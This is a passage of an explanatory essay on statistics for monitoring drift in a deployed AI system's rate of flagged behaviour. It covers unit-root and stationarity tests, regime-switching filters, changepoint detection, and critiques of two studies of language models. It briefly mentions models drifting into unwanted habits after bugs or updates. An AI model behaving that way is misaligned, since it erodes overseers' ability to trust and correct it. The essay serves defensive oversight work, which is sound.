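The effects of bugs and weight changes don't fade until someone fixes them, and the goblin habit in OpenAI's models even grew. A faulty setting corrupted Claude Sonnet 4's output for eight days in 2025, but that duration reflects only how long Anthropic took to roll it back. A viral prompt's effect does fade, but the prompt usually spreads first, so the effect may peak several days after the prompt appears. A first-order autoregression can't represent this delay because it makes every shock largest on its first day. Models that use several previous days can produce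 a later peak, so Lopez and colleagues define the half-life as the time until the effect falls below half and stays there.

Fitting one autoregressive coefficient to a series with a permanent shift can make the shift look short-lived. Suppose the expected count is 10 for 100 days and 16 for the next 100, with only sampling noise around each level. The shift contributes a variance of 9 and the noise variance averages 13, so the correlation between neighbouring days is about $9/22 = 0.41$. That implies a half-life of 19 hours, even though the rise never faded. The operator could catch the mistake by comparing days a week apart. Their correlation is still close to 0.4, while an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.41 predicts almost zero.

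Averaging over different causes is no better. Suppose nine out of ten rises come from viral prompts whose effect shrinks by 30% a day, and the tenth comes from a bug. Each starts with 6 extra flags. After ten days, the viral rises have about 0.2 extra flags each and the bug still has 6, so the average of about 0.75 would be a wrong forecast for all ten.

A separate half-life for each cause would be more useful, but estimating it requires several examples of that cause. If the effect of a viral prompt fades more slowly, with a coefficient of 0.9 instead of 0.7, it produces about 13 more flags over the first week. Chance alone moves a weekly total by about 10, so one episode isn't enough to tell which coefficient is right. Ten similar episodes would normally be enough, as long as nobody had cut them short with a repair.

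## What can unit-root tests say about drift?

Two months of daily counts often can't rule out a coefficient of exactly 1, at which shocks never fade. Economists have had tests for this value, called unit-root tests, since the 1970s, because they wanted to know whether the output a country loses in a recession ever comes back. The tests use all the ups and downs in a series, so an operator can learn from them how shocks to a system usually behave, but Monday's jump may behave differently.

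### The Dickey–Fuller test

David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published the standard test in 1979. It takes the first-order autoregression and subtracts yesterday's value from both sides:

$$\Delta y_t = a + \gamma y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \gamma = \phi - 1$$

Here $\Delta y_t$ is the change in the count since yesterday. If falls tend to follow high counts, $\gamma$ is negative and shocks fade. If $\gamma$ is zero, the series is a random walk, and its current level doesn't help predict whether it will rise or fall tomorrow. The test statistic is the estimate of $\gamma$ divided by its standard error.

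Suppose 60 days of counts give an estimated $\phi$ of 0.846. Then $\gamma$ is −0.154, its standard error is about 0.069 and the statistic is −2.2. In an ordinary regression, a statistic below −1.64 would be significant at the 5% level. The Dickey–Fuller threshold is −2.86, and slightly lower for short series, so this operator can't reject a unit root.

The usual threshold is wrong because it applies when the explanatory variable settles around a fixed average, which a random walk never does. Cavaliere (2003), in *Limited time series with a unit root*, gives the distribution that the estimate follows in a long series with a true unit root and a known starting point:

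$$n(\hat\phi - 1) \;\to\; \frac{B(1)^2 - 1}{2\int_0^1 B(s)^2\,ds}$$

*B* is a continuous-time random walk, scaled so that its end point $B(1)$ has a standard normal distribution. The denominator is always positive, so the estimate falls below 1 whenever $B(1)$ is between −1 and 1, which happens 68% of the time. Estimating the baseline from the same data pushes the estimate down further. An operator who used −1.64 as the threshold would reject a true unit root nearly half the time.

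Most researchers also add the last few days' changes to the regression to allow for short-term dependence. This version is called the augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test.

### Reversing the burden of proof

A statistical test keeps its null hypothesis, or starting assumption, unless the data contradict it strongly. The Dickey–Fuller null is a unit root. In *Testing the null hypothesis of stationarity*, Kwiatkowski, Phillips and colleagues (1992) proposed a test, now called KPSS after their initials, with the opposite null. They were responding to many studies that had failed to reject unit roots in economic data, and they pointed out that the data might contain too little information to reject them.

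The KPSS test splits the series into a level that may wander and noise around it, much like the local-level model. Under its null the level never moves, and the series is stationary, meaning that it keeps varying around the same average in the same way. The statistic is

$$\text{KPSS} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{S_t^2}{s^2(k)}$$

where $S_t$ is the running total of deviations from the average up to day *t*, and $s^2(k)$ is an estimate of the noise that allows for correlation between days up to *k* apart. In a stationary series the deviations soon cancel. If the series spends weeks on one side of its average, the running total grows large. The 5% threshold is 0.463.

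Suppose the expected daily count is 10 for 30 days and 16 for the next 30. The average is 13, so the running total of deviations from it falls by 3 a day to −90 and then climbs back to zero. The statistic is about 2.1 with $k=0$, 0.9 with $k=4$ and 0.6 with $k=8$. The test rejects a constant level each time, but the statistic is more than three times as large with $k=0$ as with $k=8$.

Amano and van Norden (1992), in *Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof*, explain how to read the two tests together:

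| Dickey–Fuller | KPSS | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a unit root | Doesn't reject stationarity | Shocks fade |
| Doesn't reject a unit root | Rejects stationarity | Shocks last |
| Doesn't reject a unit root | Doesn't reject stationarity | The data can't settle the question |
| Rejects a unit root | Rejects stationarity | At least one test is wrong, perhaps because neither model fits |

Economists' results still often fall in the last two rows. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) warns that both tests tend to give ambiguous results for inflation, and recommends using them as complementary diagnostics rather than decisive tests.

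### The crash of 1929

In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested long US economic series for unit roots and could not reject a unit root in most of them. The result suggested that ordinary economic shocks had permanent effects.

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that the standard tests can't reject a unit root, even in a very long record, if the series varies around a trend that changes once. The tests fit one trend to the whole record, so the series seems to stray from it for years at a time. Perron allowed the Nelson–Plosser series to drop to a lower level in 1929, and allowed growth in postwar output to slow after 1973. He could then reject a unit root for most of the series. He concluded that the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil price shock were the only shocks with lasting effects.

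Deployed AI systems probably also face both everyday shocks that fade and occasional bugs that last, so a test that gives one answer for all shocks suits them poorly.

Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash*, objected that Perron had treated the break dates, 1929 and 1973, as fixed in advance, even though economists already knew from the data that something had happened in those years. Picking the most obvious break on a chart gives a better fit than picking a date blindly, so a test that doesn't account for this choice rejects a unit root too easily. Zivot and Andrews therefore estimated the date from the data and calculated thresholds that allow for the search. They found weaker evidence against a unit root than Perron had in many of his series. The evidence was stronger in several others, including real GNP, according to FORRT's *The Great Crash, the Oil Price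 Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*.

An operator who wants to know whether a release on 4 March moved the rate can use Perron's method, because the date comes from the release log. But if the operator sees a jump on the chart and then looks through the log for a release near it, they need the stricter thresholds. A company that changes something every day will always have a release near the jump, so the operator has in effect chosen the date from the data.

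### Too few half-lives

Amano and van Norden simulated 10,000 series of each length with a coefficient of 0.85, which in daily data means a half-life of just over four days. Shocks to these series fade quickly, so the correct classification is "stationary". The ADF test used four lagged changes.

| Days of data | ADF alone fails to reject a unit root | Both tests point to a unit root | Inconclusive | Both tests point to stationarity |
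|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89% | 28% | 62% | 10% |
| 100 | 64% | 27% | 43% | 30% |
| 200 | 9% | 5% | 34% | 61% |

Adding KPSS prevents many wrong conclusions, mostly by making the results inconclusive instead. But KPSS is also biased here and often misclassifies slow fading as a wandering level. At 100 days, it wrongly rejected stationarity in 33% of the series with $k=4$ and 88% with $k=0$, compared with the intended 5%.

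When the simulated series did have a unit root, both tests pointed to one 64% of the time at 50 days and 92% at 200 days. If an operator initially considers a unit root and a coefficient of 0.85 equally likely, and both tests then point to a unit root, its probability rises from 50% to only 70% with 50 days of data, but to 94% with 200 days.

The power of the test depends mainly on how many half-lives the record covers, so counting every hour instead of every day barely helps. Fifty days contain 1,200 hours, but a daily coefficient of 0.85 corresponds to an hourly coefficient of 0.993, which is much harder to tell from 1. In the simulations, 50 days covered about 12 half-lives and 200 days about 47. If the half-life were two weeks, 47 half-lives would take nearly two years, and few companies leave a model unchanged for that long.

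### A rate with a floor

A behaviour rate must stay between 0% and 100%, so it can't drift without limit. Cavaliere studied series that behave like a random walk until they reach a limit and have to turn back. Cavaliere and Xu (2014) explain in *Testing for unit roots in bounded time series* that ordinary tests reject a unit root too often in such series, because these turns look like fading shocks.

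The size of the error depends on the distance from the starting point to the limit, relative to how far the series would typically wander during the record. In the running example, the floor is 10 flags below the baseline. If the level moves at random by about 1 flag a day, it typically wanders 10 flags in 100 days, and Cavaliere's simulations imply a threshold of −3.00 instead of −2.86. Over a year, the threshold would be about −3.3.

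This correction can change the result. The US male unemployment rate from 1948 to 1999 gives a statistic of −2.96, which passes the ordinary threshold for rejecting a unit root but not Cavaliere's corrected threshold, given as −3.42 in his text and −3.47 in his table. Nelson and Plosser also rejected a unit root for unemployment, which was an exception in their study, and the floor may be part of the reason.

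People can also impose limits. Between 1987 and 1993, several European governments kept their currencies within 2.25% of an agreed rate against the German mark. In the ordinary test, the French franc appeared to keep returning to its average, but after the correction, the limits alone could explain this. The Irish pound still showed a tendency to return to its average within the limits. A company that rolls back its model whenever the count passes 20 creates a similar upper limit.

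Cavaliere and Xu developed versions of the ADF test with thresholds simulated for the series' limits. *boundedur* (Alkhalaf, 2026) provides free software that runs these tests, including on series with only a lower limit.

### Noise, odd days and updates

Sampling noise, which makes shocks look shorter-lived than they are, also leads to false rejections. In the running example's terms, one of Amano and van Norden's simulations has a level that wanders by about 0.7 flags a day beneath the usual noise. Over 200 days, such a level would typically move by 10 flags, as much as the whole baseline. The ADF test is meant to wrongly reject a unit root only 5% of the time, but it did so in 16% of the 50-day series, 28% of the 100-day series and 36% of the 200-day series. Another common unit-root test, Phillips–Perron, wrongly rejected one about 99% of the time.

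An isolated outlier has the same effect. If one day has 40 flags and the next has 10, the fall of 30 after a high count pulls the estimate of $\gamma$ towards −1. The operator can avoid this by giving the outlying day its own term in the regression, but must first decide that it was a one-day event.

A level shift after an update has the opposite effect, as in Perron's work. When noise and a shift occur together, the result depends on how many lagged changes the test includes. In the 60-day example, with 30 days at 10 expected flags and 30 at 16, the Dickey–Fuller statistic is typically about −5 with no lagged changes, −3.2 with one, −2.4 with two and −1.7 with four. An analyst who included no lagged changes would therefore easily reject a unit root, while one who included four would not reject it.

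Grading 20,000 conversations a day instead of 2,000 doesn't solve this problem. The statistic is then only about −2.2, even without lagged changes. The extra data remove most of the noise that had made the series seem to correct itself, so the unremoved shift looks more like a unit root.

### When persistence itself changes

Shocks may fade before a certain date and persist after it. This could happen if a company began training its model on the model's own answers and each round passed all the excess bad behaviour on to the next.

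Kim proposed a test for such a change in 2000. It splits the record at a possible date and compares the running totals on the two sides:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n_2^2}\sum_{\text{after}} S_t^2}{\frac{1}{n_1^2}\sum_{\text{before}} S_t^2}$$

Each side of the split uses deviations from its own average, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of days before and after the split. A large ratio suggests that shocks have begun to last. Because the date of the split is usually unknown, the test calculates the ratio for many dates and uses the largest value or an average. In 2004 Busetti and Taylor extended this approach to the opposite change, in which lasting shocks begin to fade. The ratio is then small, so the test uses its inverse.

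Suppose the expected daily count is steady at 10 flags and then starts to wander by about 1 flag from one day to the next. With 30 days of data on each side of the change, the expected value of the ratio's numerator is about 7 times that of its denominator. With 100 days on each side, it is nearly 70 times.

A level shift can make this test misleading too. In the 60-day example, splitting the record on the day of the shift gives a ratio of about 1.6, because the level is steady on both sides. Splitting it on day 20 gives about 12, because the second part then contains the shift. An analyst who searches for the largest ratio would find the 12 and could mistake one permanent step for a new tendency to wander.

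An operator could repeat such tests as data arrive. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* studies a related approach, which recalculates the Dickey–Fuller statistic on a growing part of the record and adjusts its thresholds for the repeated testing. Daily monitoring would need a similar adjustment to limit false alarms. In the running example, the ratio would take weeks to grow large.

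### Word drift on Moltbook

Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, applied the ADF test to Moltbook, the network of AI agents that Kopteva studied, and compared Moltbook with two forums used by people, Reddit and Taiwan's PTT. They represented each word's meaning in each period as a list of numbers, based on the words that appeared near it. They then measured how far the meanings moved from one period to the next and averaged over many words.

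| Community | Changes measured | ADF p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | 44 daily | 0.331 |
| Reddit | 59 daily | 0.001 |
| PTT | 170 monthly | 0.020 |

The unit-root test on the Moltbook series doesn't support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the series is non-stationary and that meanings there "lack a stable baseline to return to". Its p-value of 0.331 means only that the data are compatible with a unit root. In Amano and van Norden's simulations, 89% of the 50-day series gave the same result even though shocks to them halved in about four days. Lin and colleagues did not report a KPSS test, which might have shown whether the data were sufficient to settle the question.

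Lin and colleagues' other figures suggest that the daily movements do fade. On Moltbook, the correlation between one day's average movement and the next day's was 0.579. With 44 observations, a Dickey–Fuller regression without lagged changes would give a statistic of roughly −3.4, enough to reject a unit root. They let an automatic rule choose the number of lagged changes, which probably explains why their test did not reject one.

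They also note that the correlation turns negative at a distance of seven days, and take this as a sign of an oscillating trend. But the correlations in any finite series, measured around its own average, add up to −0.5 across all distances, so positive correlations at short distances guarantee negative ones further out.

The results for Reddit and PTT are evidence that the pace of change there returns to an average. They don't show that Moltbook is different, because two series that behave alike can still produce a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other.

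The paper's main claim is that AI communities have a short memory. For individual words, the correlation between one week's movement and the next was 0.167 on Moltbook and 0.313 on Reddit. Lin and colleagues say the ADF results support this pattern. But a unit root would mean that shocks to the pace of change never fade, which is the opposite of a short memory.

### Counts that return from a unit root

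Statisticians usually treat a unit root as proof that a series is not stationary. Lu and Zhu (2026), in *Stationary Unit Roots and Inference in Softplus INGARCH Models*, found an exception among models designed for counts. In the standard version, each day's count $X_t$ has a Poisson distribution with mean

$$M_t = \omega + \alpha X_{t-1} + \beta M_{t-1}$$

If $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1, shocks fade. If it equals 1, the model has a unit root and the expected count rises every day by $\omega$, which must be positive to keep the mean above zero.

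The softplus version passes the right-hand side through $c\log(1+e^{x/c})$. This leaves large values almost unchanged but turns negative ones into small positive ones, so $\omega$ can be negative. Lu and Zhu prove that when $\omega$ is negative, the series is stationary even if $\alpha+\beta = 1$, provided $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1.

When the count is high, the expected count falls by the same amount each day, however high it is. A rise therefore has no fixed half-life, and one twice as large takes about twice as long to fade. The decline can also be extremely slow. Lu and Zhu fitted the model to monthly break-ins in Wollondilly, Australia, which averaged about 11, and estimated $\alpha+\beta$ at 0.9997 and $\omega$ at −0.031. If $\alpha+\beta$ were exactly 1, a rise of 6 would take about 16 years to fade. An operator would have to treat shocks to a series like that as lasting, even though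 the series is technically stationary.

Lu and Zhu's test for $\alpha+\beta=1$ is convenient because the ordinary −1.64 threshold is valid in long series, but its power varies greatly. For simulated series with a true sum of 0.95, it rejected a unit root 94% of the time at 500 observations when each count depended strongly on the one before. In another design, where the counts averaged about 1, it rejected only 8% of the time at 500 observations and 61% at 10,000.

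The result also depends on *c*, which the analyst has to choose. Lu and Zhu simulated series of 1,500 observations with a true sum of 0.95 and $c=1$. Their test rejected a unit root in every series when they ran it with $c=1$, but failed to reject in 82% of them when they used $c=3$ and in 99.9% when they used $c=4$. They recommend reporting results for several values of *c*.

### Uses in safety monitoring

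These tests are too slow to help with a rise that has just begun. After 60 normal days and five days with 16 expected flags each, the KPSS statistic averages about 0.4 even with $k=0$, which is below its threshold. By then the CUSUM has usually raised an alarm. A later KPSS rejection would show that the level had changed, but not whether it would return to normal.

Unit-root tests are more useful for checking the assumptions behind a monitor, if the operator has several hundred days of past counts. The CUSUM and the half-life calculations both rely on a fixed baseline. If KPSS rejects stationarity over a long period with no known release or change in traffic, the baseline may be changing, and the operator should update it regularly. If the ADF test can't reject a unit root, the operator shouldn't use a short estimated half-life as a reason to wait.

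If both tests reject, a break is a likely explanation. The operator can rerun the tests, allowing for a shift at each known release date. The operator can also simulate counts with the system's own sample size, noise and release dates, once with shocks that fade and once with shocks that last. If the tests can't distinguish the two sets of simulated data, their results on the real data are very weak evidence for either kind of shock.

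## Do regime-switching models separate the two kinds better?

Half-lives and unit-root tests treat all shocks in a series alike. A regime-switching model assumes that the system moves between a few states, or regimes, each with its own behaviour rate. Perron allowed for one break in a series, at a date he chose. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, let breaks recur at unknown dates and estimated the probability of each regime at each date. He applied the method to US output after the Second World War, which switched repeatedly between growth and contraction.

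### Hamilton's filter

Suppose a system averages 10 flags a day in the normal regime and 16 in the bad one. Each day, it has a 1% chance of entering the bad regime if it is in the normal one, and a 5% chance of leaving the bad regime if it is already there. Normal periods then last 100 days on average and bad ones last $1/0.05 = 20$ days.

The operator sees only the counts, so the filter keeps a probability *p* that the system is in the bad regime. Each day it first allows for a switch since yesterday:

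$$\tilde p_t = 0.95\,p_{t-1} + 0.01\,(1-p_{t-1})$$

It then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new count, which is the same ratio that the CUSUM uses:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{\tilde p_t}{1-\tilde p_t} \times 1.6^{X_t}e^{-6}$$

A day with 18 flags multiplies the odds of the bad regime by 11.7, and a day with 10 flags multiplies them by 0.27. The table starts from a 1% probability of the bad regime and covers three days with 18 flags and three with 10.

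| Day | Flags | Probability before the count | Probability after the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 2 | 18 | 19% | 73% |
| 3 | 18 | 70% | 96% |
| 4 | 10 | 92% | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 71% | 40% |
| 6 | 10 | 39% | 15% |

The operator doesn't have to know the two rates and the two switching chances beforehand. For any choice of these four values, the filter also gives the probability of each count given the earlier ones, and maximum likelihood chooses the values that make the whole record most probable.

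A single extreme day can mislead the filter. If the count on day 1 were 40, the probability would rise from 1% to above 99.9%, and a count of 10 the next day would lower it only to 84%.

### No memory of how long an episode has lasted

A 96% probability of the bad regime means that the rate has almost certainly risen, but it doesn't show whether the rise will last. In this model, the chance of leaving the bad regime is 5% on both its first day and its sixtieth. The expected time left is 20 days in both cases, so knowing how long the episode has lasted doesn't help the operator predict when it will end.

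The model also assumes that every rise will eventually end by itself. To represent a bug that lasts until someone fixes it, the model would need a regime with no chance of ending by itself, and the operator can't get that from a single 5% figure averaged over bugs and viral crazes.

Hamilton's regimes described the growth of output, whereas the regimes here describe the level of the behaviour rate. His estimates link a typical recession to a permanent 3% drop in output, because growth returns to normal without making up the loss. If an operator fitted regimes to daily changes in the behaviour rate, the model could classify the system as back in its "normal" regime while the rate stayed high.

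### Two kinds of episode

The model can tell transient rises from persistent ones if it includes two kinds of bad episode. Suppose 80% of episodes are short and have a 50% chance of ending each day, while the other 20% are long and have a 2% chance. Both kinds produce 16 flags a day. If an episode has already lasted *n* days, the probability that it is the long kind is

$$P(\text{long}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.98^n}{0.2 \times 0.98^n + 0.8 \times 0.5^n}$$

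| Days lasted | Probability of the long kind | Chance of ending in the next day | Expected days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 12 |
| 1 | 33% | 34% | 18 |
| 3 | 65% | 19% | 33 |
| 5 | 88% | 8% | 44 |

The expected time left now increases as the episode goes on, because most short episodes have ended by the fifth day. An operator can use these probabilities directly to decide when to roll back.

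The operator needs only a rough estimate of how long the long episodes last. If they never ended by themselves, the probability that an episode is long, given that it has lasted five days, would be 89% instead of 88%. The other two assumptions matter much more. The five-day figure falls to 60% if only 5% of episodes are long, and to 57% if short episodes have a 30% chance of ending each day.

The formula assumes that the operator can see whether the episode is still going on. When the counts are noisy, the operator can instead run Hamilton's filter with three regimes (normal, short and long). Suppose the system was certainly normal yesterday, the daily chance of a new episode is 1%, and the next five days each have 18 flags.

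| Day | Normal | Short episode | Long episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| 3 | 16% | 45% | 39% |
| 4 | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| 5 | 3% | 22% | 75% |

By the third day, the filter assigns a fairly high probability to something being wrong, but it still rates a short episode as slightly more likely than a long one. Both kinds produce the same counts, so the filter can distinguish them only by how long the rise has lasted.

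### When the new level is unknown

Hamilton's model works best when the system keeps returning to the same few regimes. A new bug may raise the rate to a level nobody has seen before. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe a method that treats each new level as unknown. Fearnhead and Liu independently published a similar method the same year.

The method tracks the run length, which is the time since the last change. Each day, every possible run either continues and becomes a day longer, or ends and gives way to a new one. The method weights each possibility by how well that run's data predicted the new count, and by a hazard function, the chance that a run ends at a given age:

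$$H(\tau) = \frac{P(\text{run lasts exactly } \tau)}{P(\text{run lasts at least } \tau)}$$

Adams and MacKay used a constant hazard in all three of their examples, such as 1 in 250 per business day for share prices. As in Hamilton's model, the chance of a change therefore doesn't depend on how long the current regime has lasted. The example most like a count of flags was a record of British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962, which they modelled as a weekly count with an unknown rate.

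In the running example, suppose the operator knows that the rate was 10 flags a day until yesterday and has a 1% chance of changing each day. The operator expects the level after any change to be around 16, give or take 8, modelled here with a gamma distribution. If each of the next three days has 18 flags, the changepoint method puts the probability of a change at 5%, then 37%, then 87%. Hamilton's two-state filter, starting from the same certainty, gives 11%, 59% and 94%. The changepoint method takes longer because it has to estimate the new level as well as detect the change.

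The changepoint method can also detect rises that a two-state filter misses. If the count stayed at 12 indefinitely, the filter would keep the probability of the bad regime at only about 2%, because 12 is closer to 10 than to 16. The changepoint method could eventually identify 12 as a new level.

But the method doesn't retain old levels, so when a rise ends, it treats the return to 10 flags as another change to an unknown level, not as a recovery. It also uses the same hazard function for normal and bad runs, so an operator would have to change the method to add the two-kinds calculation.

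### Ignoring outliers

The standard method can register a single extreme day as two changes, one up and one down. Researchers have tried to prevent this by limiting how much one observation can count.

In *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018) made an observation's influence grow with its distance from the prediction, then shrink when that distance is very large. They proved, for a common type of regression model, that an operator can choose settings under which no single outlier, however extreme, makes a change appear more likely than not. On real data, the share of reported changes that were false fell from over 90% to zero.

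Knoblauch and colleagues found that it hardly helps to use a distribution with heavier tails, which treats extreme values as fairly common. This makes an extreme value more probable if nothing has changed, but also if a new run has just begun, so the ratio of the two probabilities stays about the same.

Their method was slow. Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023) developed one that ran more than ten times faster in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*. They tested it on minute-by-minute share prices from a day in April 2013 when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index dropped 150 points within seconds and then recovered. The standard method detected three changes that day, while the robust one detected none. Both detected the lasting fall in cryptocurrency prices when the exchange FTX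 collapsed in 2022.

They also compared the methods on ten artificial series, each with six real changes and 2% outliers.

| Method | Share of reported changes that were real | Share of real changes found | Average delay (observations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 91% | 88% | 1.64 |
| Standard | 60% | 83% | 1.05 |

Altamirano and colleagues conclude that robustness causes no delay. The average delay was longer with the robust method, but it varied so much between runs that ten series are too few to tell whether robustness was the cause.

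Like capping the CUSUM, robust methods remove one-day pulses but don't distinguish a five-day rise from a permanent one. They also give little weight to the first day of a very large lasting rise.

### How well it works live

Economists have used switching models for decades to recognise recessions as they happen. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) sets the official dates of US recessions, and it waits until it is confident. In December 1992 it announced that a recession had ended in March 1991, 21 months earlier.

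In *A Comparison of the Real-Time Performance of Business Cycle Dating Methods*, Chauvet and Piger (2008) replayed about 30 years of data as they stood at the time. Their switching model found the committee's turning points without false alarms and recognised the ends of recessions considerably sooner than the committee announced them. The committee is easy to beat on speed because it deliberately waits to avoid changing its dates.

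A test like this has to use the original data because later figures can make a model look better than it was. In *Does the Survey of Professional Forecasters Help Predict the Shape of Recessions*, Eo and Morley (2023) report that official data in early 1990 still showed a 0.44% fall in output for the second quarter of 1986, and their model gave a high probability of a contraction. Later data showed growth of 0.45%, and the contraction disappeared. Operators have the same problem if people regrade old conversations or the judge changes.

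The estimate for a past day can also change a lot as new data arrive, even if the old data stay the same. In the running example, the filter gives a 19% probability of the bad regime on the evening of the first day with 18 flags. After two more days with 18 flags, the revised probability for that first day is 92%. If the next two days have 10 flags each instead, the revised probability is 3%. A chart of revised probabilities will therefore make changes look much sharper than they did at the time. An operator should judge a filter by the probabilities it gave each evening.

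### Recessions that last and recessions that fade

Eo and Morley's model has one regime for growth and separate regimes for persistent and transient recessions. Lost output never comes back after the persistent kind, called L-shaped, but does after the transient kind, called U-shaped. In a U-shaped recession, output falls by 1.89% a quarter relative to its usual growth. For every quarter of decline, it then gains an extra 0.38% in each of five later quarters, which makes up the loss.

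The length of a recession barely helps to tell the two kinds apart. The estimated chance of staying in recession for another quarter is 74% for the L-shaped kind and 71% for the U-shaped kind, so they last 3.8 and 3.4 quarters on average. The model has to separate them by how steep the fall is and whether a recovery follows.

Eo and Morley therefore added professional forecasters' predictions to the data as if they were future observations. The model then classified each of the last four recessions the same way at its low point as it did later with the full data. It labelled 1990–91 and 2001 as L-shaped, and 2007–09 and 2020 as U-shaped. The forecasts of output were often inaccurate, but they contained enough information about the recovery to identify the type of recession.

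This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Random guessing would get four out of four right one time in 16. Eo and Morley also chose their methods after all four recessions were over, though they argue that an economist could plausibly have made the same choices at the time. The "right" answers come from their own model, and other researchers using similar models have classified the 2007–09 recession as L-shaped. Eo and Morley reply that growth had already started to slow before that recession, so the recession didn't cause all of the later shortfall. Classifying a recession depends on what would have happened without it, just as classifying an AI system's drift depends on the system's baseline.

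An operator could borrow the idea of adding outside information. Engineers who have seen the release log and the flagged conversations may have a useful opinion about whether a rise will fade, even if they can't predict next week's count.

### Too few episodes, or the wrong ones

A switching model has to be fitted to past switches. In the running example, a full cycle of one normal and one bad period takes 120 days on average, so observing five bad periods takes about 20 months. If those five last 20 days on average, the 95% interval for the true average is still about 10 to 62 days. Most companies will have replaced the AI model before they have even that much data.

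The two-kinds calculation needs even more data. If 2 of 10 past episodes were long, the true share of long episodes could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A new rise that has lasted three days could therefore have anywhere from a 16% to a 90% chance of being the long kind.

An operator can start with a reasonable guess about the share and update it as episodes occur. The estimate will still be uncertain, so the operator can try several starting guesses and see whether the decision changes. Pooling episodes from several products also helps if the episodes have similar causes.

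Repairs also make it harder to estimate how long episodes naturally last, because they cut some short. Suppose a company has had 10 episodes totalling 60 bad days, and four episodes ended by themselves while six ended with a rollback. Only the four natural endings should count, and dividing them by 60 days gives a daily ending chance of 6.7%, or an average length of 15 days. Counting all 10 endings would give 17% and 6 days. Even the 15-day estimate is right only if the timing of rollbacks was unrelated to how long the episodes would otherwise have lasted. If engineers mostly roll back episodes that look like bugs, the remaining record will make episodes seem to fade too quickly.

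New failures may also be unlike the old ones. The covid-19 recession was so extreme that Eo and Morley had to add a term for it to their model, and they estimated the shock at about five times the usual size. An operator whose past episodes all came from viral prompts has no data on how long a fault in the serving software would last, but the filter would still produce a probability based on the wrong kind of episode.

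The operator may also be tracking the wrong measure. Kaplan found that a single overall score would have missed a change in a model's behaviour, because the change affected only some of the tendencies he measured. A switching model fitted to that score would have found only one regime.

### Switching or slow fading?

Diebold and Inoue (2001), in *Long Memory and Regime Switching*, proved that a series with only a few regime switches is easily confused with one that has long memory, so two very different models can fit the same record. In a long-memory series, shocks fade more and more slowly, so they have no fixed half-life.

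An earlier version of the paper, *Long Memory and Structural Change* (1999), includes simulations with the same switching probabilities as the running example, 1% and 5% per observation. The two regimes differed by one standard deviation of the noise. The series had no true long memory, so a standard test should have given a false positive in 5% of them, but the rate was 48% in series with 300 observations. Part of the error came from the test itself, which gave false positives in about 14% of series of that length even when the level almost never changed. The regimes in the running example are further apart relative to the noise, so false positives would probably be more common there.

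Under switching, the rate can drop back to normal in a single day, while under long memory it returns slowly. An operator with 300 days of counts and only two or three bad periods may not be able to tell which explanation is right.

Diebold and Inoue don't think researchers should always try to decide which description is "true", because either can be convenient for forecasting. They also point to simulations by Clements and Krolzig in which plain autoregressions often forecast better than switching models, even when the data switched between regimes.

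That is a good argument against using a switching model to forecast the average count, but an operator deciding on a repair needs to know more than the average. In the two-kinds example, a week after a rise begins, there is an 18% chance that the expected count will still be 16 flags and an 82% chance that it will be back at 10. The average forecast of 11.1 looks like a minor problem and doesn't show that the problem could last.

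### Uses on language models

No published study appears to have fitted a regime-switching model to the daily behaviour rate of a deployed language model. Xie describes lasting changes after release as regime changes and warns that error guarantees calculated under the old regime may no longer hold. But the monitoring method she proposes detects a single change and does not estimate how long the new regime will last.

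Researchers have used regimes on much shorter timescales. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) cites Hamilton and sorts the steps in a model's written reasoning into four regimes, one of which may represent failure loops. It uses four partly to keep the calculations manageable and describes the real structure as more complex.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) did the closest work to behaviour monitoring in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 long series of reasoning and coding tasks, each series in one continuous conversation, and recorded whether each answer was right. They then fitted models with one to four hidden states to the first 70% of each series and tested how well these predicted the rest.

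| Series | Effect of three states instead of one on the probability given to the later results |
|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | 1.24 times as high |
| GPT-5.2, coding | 1.31 times as high |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 0.84 times as high |
| Claude, coding | 0.22 times as high |

Even the two improvements are very weak evidence for switching. In the running example, a single day with 14 flags is stronger evidence for a rise.

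Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues nevertheless fitted three states to Claude's reasoning results, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The states seemed to persist, with the worst lasting about 16 tasks on average. Their model also gave a wider range for Claude's reliability than one that treats the tasks as independent, which they took as a sign that ignoring task order leads to overconfidence.

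Their own checks make me doubt that explanation. When they shuffled the results at random, which should destroy any dependence on order, the range stayed just as wide (0.228, compared with 0.218 before). In a separate test on artificial data without any dependence, the switching model's range was almost six times as wide as the simpler model's. The extra width probably comes mostly from estimating more states than the data can support.

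On artificial data with strong switching, the method did predict later results far better than the simpler model. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues present the study as a test of the method and say that the benchmark sessions don't represent real use. They also assume that the chances of switching stay the same throughout a session, which would be wrong if a model became more likely to fail as the conversation grew longer.

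## What does it cost to react too early or too late?

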